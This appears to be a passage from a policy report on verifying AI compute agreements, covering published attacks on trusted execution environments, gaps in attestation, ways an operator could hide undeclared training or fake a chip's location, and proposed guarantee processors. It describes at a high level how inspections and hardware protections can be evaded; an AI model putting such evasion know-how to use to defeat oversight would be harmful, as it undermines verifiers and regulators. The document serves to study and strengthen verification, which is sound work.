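Since 2025 researchers have published several attacks that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers, according to KU Leuven. WireTap, from the same month, recovered a signing key that can be used to forge Intel attestations. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer type of server memory, and SecurityWeek reports that the keys it exposes can also compromise Nvidia's GPU protection. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that a later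 attack, DDRop, gave researchers full control of virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX.

| Result | Cost of equipment | Protections affected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | About $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's GPU protection through the CPU | Out of scope for Intel and AMD; AMD plans no fix |
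| DDRop | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |

All four results defeat the assumption that nobody will interfere with the connection between a processor and its memory. The manufacturers reply that they never promised to protect that connection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, repeats Intel's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, an advisory on the KU Leuven team's work, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both rule out a fix for the same reason. This position is reasonable for a company whose customers keep their servers in guarded buildings, but it leaves a verifier unprotected if the organization that employs the guards is the one tampering with the hardware.

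The attacks are also quick. The Ritual engineer says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, and the description relayed in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) gives a time of three minutes. At 15 minutes each, an operator could compromise the 13 eight-GPU servers needed to hold 100 GPUs in a little over three hours.

The Ritual engineer argues that this attack would be hard to keep quiet in a data centre, because it takes a chain of people to obtain the equipment, get it past guards and biometric locks, install it on a running server and take the data away. KU Leuven warns that the attack leaves no trace, but presumably means no trace on the machine. The engineer's argument carries some weight if the attacker is a company that must hide the fraud from its own staff, but very little if it is a state that commands the guards. Protection against a state would have to come from an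 enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering.

The GPU itself may be harder to attack this way because its high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor, with no slot where anyone could plug in a device. Yet TEE.fail got around Nvidia's protection through the CPU. The quality of the GPU's own isolation is also difficult to judge. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a proprietary system with few detailed specifications, which hampers outside researchers. An absence of published attacks on the GPU would therefore be weak evidence that it is secure.

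Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, presented at USENIX Security 2026, let a hostile cloud host read and alter protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the flaw to a missing check in the firmware of some Zen 5 processors and lists fixes that AMD has released or plans to release. Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, reports two more attacks that let a hostile host read AMD-protected machines. Mior also let the host forge the attestation report. Both attacks need control of the hypervisor, and Mior also needs control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. An outsider would have to gain that control, but a prover has it from the start.

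How much a broken TEE harms a verifier depends on what the attack lets the operator do. Much of the research concerns operators stealing customers' data. When the operator is the prover, most of the data in the machine are its own, and reading them breaks no agreement. Attacks that expose a signing key or let the operator change a running program are more damaging, because the verifier then loses its evidence. Data theft also matters when the machine holds secrets from the verifier's side, such as an auditor's test questions.

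Side channels reveal information through effects such as timing or patterns of memory access. The paper *TDXRay* traced memory accesses in Intel-protected virtual machines. In its response, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and recommends that programmers write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. A verifier could require such code for the parts that handle keys without requiring it for an entire AI model.

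Gloria Z argues that a long list of flaws doesn't show that the approach is a dead end, since complex systems always have bugs, and that years of testing by friendly attackers could build confidence. A verifier can also reject reports from machines with outdated firmware. But if a flaw allowed forged reports until it was patched in June, an inspector has reason to doubt every report signed before then. A state might also know of flaws that nobody has published.

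Hardware flaws last longer still. AMD has used new firmware to fix at least one physical attack that it considered outside its threat model, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, but the Ritual engineer points out that no update can change the circuits that encrypt memory. Replacing the processors takes years. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its coming generation of server chips but support existing machines into the early 2030s. Intel does not give security as its reason, and it is moving customers to TDX, which TEE.fail and DDRop also broke.

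### Inspecting the silicon

Outsiders cannot audit the hardware, a problem that underlies the first two premises and that Gloria Z considers the largest of all. Chip designs, supply chains and factories are closed to the people who rely on the chips. An inspector can check an attestation's signature, but not whether the chip that produced it isolates memory correctly or contains a deliberate weakness. Attestation therefore replaces trust in the operator with trust in the manufacturer. If an official auditor were allowed into the factory, outsiders would have to trust the auditor instead.

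Baker and colleagues list four open challenges for verification with security features built into AI chips:

1. **System software.** Given trusted system software, someone has to work out how to verify what code a workload runs and where its model and data are, even if the owner has disguised them.
2. **Checking a chip against its design.** Inspectors need a way to scan a finished chip's layout and confirm that it matches the code in which engineers described it.
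3. **Security designs.** Engineers have to develop heavily vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing on the chip.
4. **Adoption.** Manufacturers have to put those designs into leading AI chips.

The second and third challenges depend on each other. Experts can search a published design for weaknesses, but a factory might build something slightly different, and a scan can find the difference only if there is a trusted design to compare with. The fourth is mainly a matter of persuasion, and no verifier can complete it without the manufacturers' help. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, outlined a plausible way to meet every challenge they identified. They still expect that determined cheats will be able to get around on-chip methods until this work is much further along, and they warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

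Open designs already exist for the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds the secret key and performs the first checks. Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. This is encouraging, because rivals already share other security components, including encryption methods and the Linux kernel. But an open root of trust would cover only a small part of an accelerator. The circuits that isolate the GPU's memory and the firmware that controls them could remain secret.

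Auditability may not deserve top priority among these problems. Gloria Z classes open silicon as a problem with a known solution that requires money and will, but finds no settled design for either the custody of keys or the completeness of declarations. Even with perfectly transparent chips, a verifier would still have to establish what all of them were doing.

### What the measurement leaves out

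Sound hardware can sign a misleading report if something important was not measured. The best-documented examples come from Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Meta had built a system to summarise encrypted messages inside AMD and Nvidia TEEs, and asked Trail of Bits to examine it before launch. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records twelve weeks of effort and 28 issues, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational.

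| Weakness in the original design | Possible consequence | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Some settings loaded after the measurement | An insider could run extra code under a valid report | Strict checks on the settings |
| The measurement omitted tables that describe the hardware | A hostile host could reach protected memory | A bootloader that verifies the tables |
| The client trusted the firmware's own statement of its version | Vulnerable firmware could pass for an updated version | The client reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD |
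| The report contained no fresh random number | Someone who broke one machine once could reuse its report indefinitely | Each report now includes a random number from the connection |

In the first two cases the hash was correct but covered too little. In the other two, the client did not check the report properly. Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four, and it gave reasons for not fixing the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI and that these issues were gaps in the implementation, which it expected other companies to repeat. The Ritual engineer describes a similar weakness involving hardware tables, and the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced that weakness on AMD servers.

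Every setting, startup option and model file should either go into the hash or be treated as untrusted, like data from an attacker. That would have closed the worst gaps in WhatsApp's design. But Meta hired its auditors to find those gaps, whereas a company that intended to cheat would have a reason to leave a setting out of the hash and hope that inspectors missed it. A verifier therefore needs its own experts, with access to the whole system and enough time to test what happens when components misbehave.

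Even a complete launch measurement describes a machine only as it was when it started. A program included in the measurement may never be run. A flaw in the running kernel, the core of the operating system, could also let an intruder replace files or change settings later. A new nonce wouldn't reveal the change, because it only produces a fresh signature on the old measurement. A server that started correctly in March and was compromised in April could still return the expected hash in May.

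Designers can limit how far a running system departs from its state at launch. A stripped-down system with no remote login, command shell or package manager gives an intruder fewer ways to change anything, and has less code that could contain a fatal flaw. A measured startup program can refuse settings outside an approved list, as Tinfoil's does. Regular restarts would limit how long an unauthorised change could last, but would also interrupt the service. None of these measures proves that the running program is still the one that started.

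### Whether the program obeys the rule

Even if the measurement is complete and the approved program is still running, that program might permit a violation. A server that executes any code its users submit will produce the same clean report whether that code performs inference or trains a new model. This problem underlies the system-software challenge in Baker and colleagues' list. Narrower programs can also be too permissive. An inference server, for example, does not enforce a list of approved models unless it checks the hash of the weights its operator supplies against that list.

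Independent experts could read the source code to find such faults, but they would also need to confirm that the measured program was built from that code. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards letting outsiders reproduce WhatsApp's system images but that full reproducibility remained a challenge.

AI companies may also refuse to show parts of their code. Gloria Z suggests that the weights and the users' inputs could stay secret without much harm to an audit, since the program treats them as numbers in a calculation. Hiding the model's architecture or the serving software would be more serious, because an auditor might be unable to reason about an incomplete program. Perhaps the best compromise is a small public program that controls what the secret part can load, store and send. The auditor could then concentrate on those limits, which would have to be tight enough to exclude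 training.

The rule also has to hold up in day-to-day operations. Companies put off software updates, neglect to revoke compromised keys and let careful checks become formalities. Gloria Z says an adversary should look for such complacency before trying anything as difficult as breaking the chip.

### Computing outside the report

The report from a CVM covers only that CVM. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second CVM with a different model or without any monitoring, and that neither CVM can detect what the other is doing. The first four premises could all be true of the approved CVM while the data centre broke the agreement in the second.

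A small undeclared share can produce a large training run. Take 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform 10^19, and 1% of that is 10^17. To reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the hidden share needs

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. It assumes that the hidden chips run at full speed. If training kept them at 40% of that, the run would take about 290 days.

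Instead of setting aside 100 particular chips, the operator could hide the same 1% by diverting every chip for a short time. The whole data centre could perform 10^24 operations in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, which the operator could claim was weekend maintenance. Alternatively, the operator could divert every chip for about 14 minutes a day over the same 116 days.

One reply is to attest every chip. An inspector with a full list of the GPUs could demand a report from each, and a missing report would raise suspicion. Nvidia's design helps because a GPU in confidential mode belongs to one CVM, so a second CVM should not be able to share it unnoticed. The operator could still take the GPU back after it had reported, use it for something else and return it before the next report. Checks at random times would make that risky. If the operator diverts every chip for 14 minutes a day, a random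 check has a 1% chance of falling within that time, so 300 checks would give a 95% chance of detection, as in the earlier calculation.

Three hundred checks would take little effort, but a missed check would be hard to interpret. Servers crash and need repairs, and in a fleet of 10,000 chips this legitimate downtime could easily exceed 1%. The inspector would need some way to tell a chip that is switched off from one that is busy with undeclared work.

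Manufacturers could avoid this ambiguity by building chips that run nothing outside an approved, attested mode. A missing report would then be harmless, because a chip outside that mode could do no work. Operators can currently switch Nvidia's confidential mode on and off, so the change would require at least new firmware and possibly new chips. It would also let whoever approves the software control everything the owner runs. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The whole check would depend on the chip's own security, so a flaw in the isolation could allow undeclared work across the fleet without producing any suspicious reports.

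Another reply is to account for the data centre's total resources. The inspector uses power readings, network traffic or counters on the chips to compare the computing that the declared workloads should have required with what the chips could have done. Finding a missing 1% this way requires an error of less than 1%, which is difficult. The slowdown from confidential mode alone varies by several percentage points between workloads, so an inspector who misjudged it slightly could miss the entire hidden run.

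The operator could also exaggerate the declared work to fill the gap. The verifier can expose this by re-executing a random sample of the declared computations on other hardware to measure how much computing each job needed. The inspector could add surprise requests that a chip can answer quickly only if the declared model is in its memory. Gloria Z hopes that several imperfect signals together will be enough, but nobody has yet shown how small a hidden share they could detect. The inspector also needs an accurate chip count, because 100 uncounted chips beyond the known 10,000 would supply the same hidden 1%.

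## Checking where a chip is

Location is the simplest claim a prover can make about a chip, because it concerns the device and not its workload. An inspector needs five premises before treating signed reports as proof of compliance. A location check relies mainly on the first, that the signing key exists only inside a genuine chip. Beyond that, it relies on the fact that no reply can travel faster than light. The check reveals nothing about the owner's models or data.

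Export controls already depend on location, because the same accelerator can be legal in one country and illegal in another. CNAS argues that officials apply blanket controls because they cannot tell who holds a chip after export. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable evidence of location could let companies keep selling to countries that might otherwise face restrictions because of smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026).

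An inspector who visits a data centre cannot always tell whether the chips are there. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men's scheme sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. A replica cannot sign a message with the missing chip's key, even if it has the right sticker.

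### From delay to distance

Satellite positioning would seem the obvious method, but GPS signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. They are also easy to fake. Brass and Aarne (2024), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cite a demonstration that cost about $200. Their report, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. An undated follow-up with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, works out the procedure in more detail. In outline:

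1. The verifier sets up landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations.
2. The chip's owner opens its firewall to them, and the chip connects through its host CPU.
3. A landmark sends a random challenge and starts a clock.
4. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and sends it back.
5. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time.
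6. The verifier converts that time into a maximum distance and combines it with the results from other landmarks.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to go out and back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t

kilometres from the landmark. A round trip of 10 ms therefore places it within about 1,000 km. Radio and satellite links can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who worries about them would have to draw the circle at 1,500 km.

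Processing time on the chip also makes the circle larger. If signing takes a millisecond, the radius grows by 100 km. The host CPU could answer the timed messages faster, but the delay would then limit only the distance to the CPU, and the accelerator might be somewhere else. Products that combine the CPU and GPU in one unit reduce this problem.

A reply cannot travel faster than light, so a fast one is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, or that it is outside a forbidden country, because the owner can always delay it. IAPS suggests setting a time limit for each landmark. If a chip's reply misses the limit, the verifier cannot rule out that the chip is in a restricted place, and the owner has to provide other evidence.

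### What a circle can settle

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest. The 2,400 chips that CNAS says a smuggler moved from Malaysia to China would have failed this test after the move, because their replies would have taken at least 20 ms. A 10 ms reply could not show whether a chip was in Singapore or in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. This matters for a licence that names one data centre, but not for a rule that forbids only China.

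The method works much less well near a border. Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia are about 100 km apart, so a landmark in Gdansk can exclude Kaliningrad only if the reply takes less than 1 ms. A 3 ms reply gives a radius of 300 km, which includes both cities. A landmark farther west would help only if its circle stopped short of Kaliningrad. IAPS estimates that a private fibre line between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and a chip at the Russian end might then reply as quickly as a chip in Poland on the ordinary internet. The verifier could require replies in under 1 ms, but many chips that really are in Poland would also fail.

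Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. According to IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A reply that slow gives a radius of 35,600 km, which rules out nowhere on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. In trials with real network timings, IAPS found that a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum might reject more than half of the chips that really were nearby. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a post describing a few exercises with the method, also found frequent false alarms.

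Landmarks can reduce these errors by timing one another over known distances to measure how slow the local network usually is. The follow-up to the IAPS report proposes a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay and is right for about 95% of such measurements. This makes the circles smaller, but the limit is then statistical instead of physical, and the true distance would exceed it in the rest. An operator with an unusually fast line could also cause this error on purpose. The follow-up therefore recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before accusing anyone.

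Other systems estimate a device's most likely position, which an adversary can manipulate more easily than a maximum distance. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which added delays shifted the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. With a maximum distance, added delay only makes the circle larger. This method still depends on landmarks that have not been compromised, and IAPS cites another result in which an adversary who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimate by about 700 km. Landmarks inside a rival state would give the most precise measurements there, but they would also be the easiest for that state to seize.

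### Landmarks, prototypes and Nvidia's software

Brass and Aarne estimated that a delay-based system needing only new software on the chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. This early estimate may be too low. Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They credit both figures to Brass and Aarne, although the landmark figure alone exceeds Brass and Aarne's total.

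The number of landmarks needed depends on how precisely a rule requires chips to be located. In the research that the follow-up cites, 80 landmarks in Europe located servers to within about 100 km, and a study in the United States used 450 for similar precision. A few per continent would be enough where the nearest restricted country is thousands of kilometres away, but East Asia and eastern Europe would need many more. Even if the network cost $12.5 million a year, checking a million exported chips would cost $12.50 per chip a year, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

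*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the method highly feasible but estimated that it would take two to four years. Parts of it arrived sooner. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a location check based on communication delays to its own servers. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres.

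| System | What it measures | Is it optional? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 prototype | Delay between the chip and landmarks | A research demonstration |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Identity and location of GPUs, as well as their performance | Opt-in at launch; Nvidia now requires it of some cloud providers outside the United States |
| Topology certificates | Delay, combined with a physical fingerprint of the chip | A research demonstration |

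The last row refers to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which tested the idea on rented GPUs. The method placed a B200 within 79 km, in a region with many landmarks, and an older V100 within 298 km, where the nearest honest landmark was farther away. A 79 km radius around a landmark in Gdansk would exclude Kaliningrad, but a 298 km radius would not.

On 30 November 2026, days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) to use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and will support audits by the US Commerce Department. That is roughly 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia will also check sites in person after delivery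 but has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The software may well help find diverted chips, but the customers most likely to install it properly are those already following the rules. It also relies on Nvidia to check its own buyers. An inspector from another country would want landmarks that Nvidia does not control, and an American official who suspected the company of overlooking violations might want them too.

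### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress since May 2025, would replace this company policy with a legal requirement. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported advanced AI chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That wording permits the delay method without prescribing it. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report by ASF and the location-technology vendor GeoComply, notes that periodic physical inspections would also be an option.

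The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. At that point Congress had not released or passed the final defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

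In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the tracking requirement as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could of course do it, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This is one supporter's memory of a conversation, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Still, Nvidia now requires some customers to use its own location software, so it can hardly maintain that the task is infeasible. "Untested" is more defensible, since the published trials involved cooperative hosts and small numbers of chips, and nobody has shown how the method performs against a large smuggling operation.

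### The dispute over the H20

The Chinese authorities objected that such controls might already be in the chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

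Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a company blog post the following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, said they had no kill switches either and argued that building them in would give hackers a weakness to exploit. He distinguished hidden controls from optional software that the user manages. Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some cloud providers, which makes that distinction less clear.

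The regulator worried about back doors, which would give an outsider secret access, and kill switches, which would let an outsider stop the chip. A location check needs neither, because the delay method requires only a short signed reply. The owner can watch the reply leave the building and can block it, though the chip would then fail the check. CNAS similarly argues from history that a security feature need not be a means of surveillance. The Clipper chip, developed by the US National Security Agency, contained a back door through which officials could read private data, but the security module in Apple's iPhones protects its users.

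This is a good reply to the charge that every location check is a back door, but it does not remove the worry about remote disabling. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would slow or disable a chip whose location the verifier could not confirm. Nvidia's GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a Chinese owner who accepted a harmless location check would have to trust the company, and the government that regulates it, not to add a lock in a later update. It would be easier to trust them if outside experts could read the firmware and the owner could refuse updates. But refusing an update would leave old flaws in place, and the verifier might then stop accepting the chip's replies.

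### Copied keys and rented chips

The timing can't show where a chip is if the device key leaves the chip, because a computer beside the landmark could then answer for a chip on another continent. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose to identify each GPU by physical irregularities in its hardware. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. It is uncertain whether the fingerprints would stay distinct across millions of chips, or constant as each chip aged.

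A verifier can also ask to see the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, could pick serial numbers at random and require owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from abroad in time. The test needs no landmarks, and occasional removals would disrupt operators little, since those in one study of 1,056 GPUs already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. Staff would still have to recognise replicas and switched labels.

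Neither timing nor fingerprints can locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that the delay method cannot locate chips during shipping and storage, which is when a smuggler might prefer to divert them. A verifier with a registry of every exported chip would notice if some had never responded or had stopped responding, and could send an inspector. The registry would not include chips that a country had made for itself.

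Confirming a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, and the user may be someone the rule was meant to exclude. A company in China can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet, and they would all pass the location check. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses part of this problem. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, and it can also apply to chips already installed in them. To enforce it, officials need to know who is using the chips, and for a rule about training they would also need to know what the chips are computing. Round-trip time can't show whether an accelerator is training a forbidden model, because it is the same when the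 accelerator is idle.

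## A separate processor that monitors the accelerator

To tell training from inference, a verifier needs evidence about the data and instructions that enter and leave the accelerator. A guarantee processor, a small separate processor, could provide this evidence by observing the accelerator, checking its use against agreed rules and signing the result. The flexHEG proposal, which grew out of an idea by the researcher David Dalrymple, places this processor in a secure enclosure with the accelerator so that the owner cannot disconnect it without breaking in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the device as a substitute for a trusted third party. Rival states would struggle to find an inspector they would both trust to see everything and report only a verdict.

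### A small device that checks a large one

A verifier that relies on a TEE has to trust the accelerator, with its tens of billions of transistors and secret design. With a guarantee processor, the verifier can treat the accelerator largely as a black box and trust only the smaller device. Petrie and Aarne argue that engineers could make this device simple enough to audit and publish its design without revealing a GPU maker's trade secrets.

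A separate guarantee processor would help most when the verifier distrusts the accelerator's manufacturer. An American inspector could hardly accept an attestation that came only from a Huawei chip, but might accept a certificate from a guarantee processor that both American and Chinese experts had examined.

A guarantee processor could also expose an undeclared virtual machine running beside the attested one. That machine must send instructions and data to an accelerator to use it, and a guarantee processor on that path would observe them regardless of which software sent them. However, this does not cover accelerators that lack a guarantee processor. The processor also needs its own secret key, so a verifier would still have to consider who might hold a copy.

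The verifier could learn very little beyond whether a training run complied. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes how the processor could reduce the full record of a run to a statement that training a model with a certain hash took a certain number of operations, and then to a statement that it took fewer than an agreed limit. The parties can have the processor only issue such certificates, or have it block forbidden workloads too.

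The job needs more than a simple security chip. Petrie and Aarne ask for a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, storage for months of logs, and enough computing power to repeat the work of one streaming multiprocessor (a block of arithmetic units). A Blackwell GPU has 192 of these, so the guarantee processor would need about 0.5% as much computing power as the GPU.

### Where to put it

Engineers could build the guarantee processor into the accelerator or attach it externally. Placing it closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic makes its readings harder to falsify but requires more help from the manufacturer.

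| Place | What it could observe | How easily an owner could falsify the readings | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the processor die | Instructions, memory and internal state | Very hard, because the signals stay inside the silicon | The accelerator's designer |
| Chiplet in the same package | Data passing between the die and its surroundings | Hard, because an attacker has to work inside the package | The accelerator's designer |
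| Network card | Traffic between servers, and memory through a direct read | Hard for the traffic, easier for the memory reads | The card's maker and the data centre |
| Management module | Power use and the state of the board, possibly memory | Easiest, because the workload does not pass through it | Mainly the data centre |

Nvidia's GPUs already have suitable processors on the die. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each GPU contains 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open processor architecture, and that some of these cores serve as a system processor with access to the entire GPU. Nvidia could presumably add guarantee logic with a firmware update. But outsiders would again have to trust a closed chip to run the logic correctly, which a separate processor is meant to avoid. Firmware on existing chips also depends on secure boot, which attackers with physical access have sometimes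 defeated.

A separate chip is easier to audit and could work with accelerators from several manufacturers. But somebody could divert accelerators before anyone attaches the guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator won't run without its guarantee processor. This would require a change to the accelerator and the manufacturer's cooperation. Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die avoids the diversion problem, because the factory makes both together.

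Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card handles 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second and already contains programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon fits its own cards in its NVL72 racks. It also uses its Nitro cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart, which is a commercial precedent for putting a security boundary on the network card.

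The card would still miss the NVLink traffic inside a rack. A guarantee processor in the card would observe a training run that spans 30 racks, but might collect little information about one that fits in a single rack. It could read the GPUs' memory to compensate, but those readings pass through other components that a sophisticated owner might have altered.

The management module would be the simplest to replace because a standard called DC-SCM lets operators swap it without changing the motherboard. A failed experiment on the module would also be unlikely to slow the accelerator. It therefore looks suitable for early trials but poorly suited to providing evidence against a state.

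### The interlock and the cost of encryption

An interlock is a monitoring component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass. A passive monitor can miss data or receive a false copy, while an interlock handles the data the accelerator actually uses. It can also withhold data, so the guarantee processor can enforce a rule without damaging the chip.

The interlock can encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure, so that only approved devices can use it. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a group of accelerators would start a job as follows:

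1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of its recipients, either from a local table or from an outside authority that may refuse permission.
3. It generates a random session key for the data it will send.
4. It encrypts that session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
5. The recipients decrypt the session key and load it into the circuits that will decrypt the incoming data.

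If the parties choose the outside authority, it learns the size and layout of each cluster before work begins. It could approve the small groups that a company needs for inference and refuse to join thousands of accelerators for training. The local table reveals less and works even when no authority is available, but someone trustworthy has to compile it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them.

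Each device uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. An attacker who breaks into one device therefore gets the keys of every device that sends to it, and could read or forge their messages. To make forgery detectable, each sender could occasionally sign a hash of its recent traffic with its private key, which it never shares.

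Encryption takes work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the common method AES-GCM needs about 75 operations per byte, roughly 50 to encrypt the data and 25 to authenticate them. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit integer operations a second. If the traffic is b bytes a second, encryption takes a share of that capacity equal to

75b ÷ (1.98 × 10^15).

| Traffic encrypted on an H100 | Data rate | Operations a second | Share of the H100's capacity |
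|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11.4% |

The published calculation for PCIe mistakenly lists the memory's data rate instead of PCIe's, but its 0.5% result is correct for 128 GB/s. All three figures are rough. Dedicated circuits would be more efficient than the GPU's general arithmetic units, and they can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrive, so encrypting adds almost no delay.

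An interlock is easier to build farther from the die, where there is less data to encrypt. The memory of a Rubin GPU moves about 22 TB/s, and encrypting it would take an estimated 1.65 × 10^15 operations a second, or 83% of an H100's capacity. Its network card moves only 200 GB/s, and encrypting that would take less than 1%. Since these estimates were made, Nvidia has built NVLink encryption into its Blackwell GPUs, so new hardware may not have to add the full overhead. But an interlock would require the guarantee processor to control the encryption keys, which Nvidia's closed circuits currently hold.

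Encryption accounts for only part of the overhead. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance an accelerator would lose if a guarantee processor mediated all its traffic. An easier design would let the processor read a buffer on the data path and leave the encryption to other circuits. If full encryption proved too demanding, devices could authenticate randomly chosen pieces of traffic, but Petrie and colleagues warn that this would be more complex and more open to unexpected attacks.

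### From observations to a verdict

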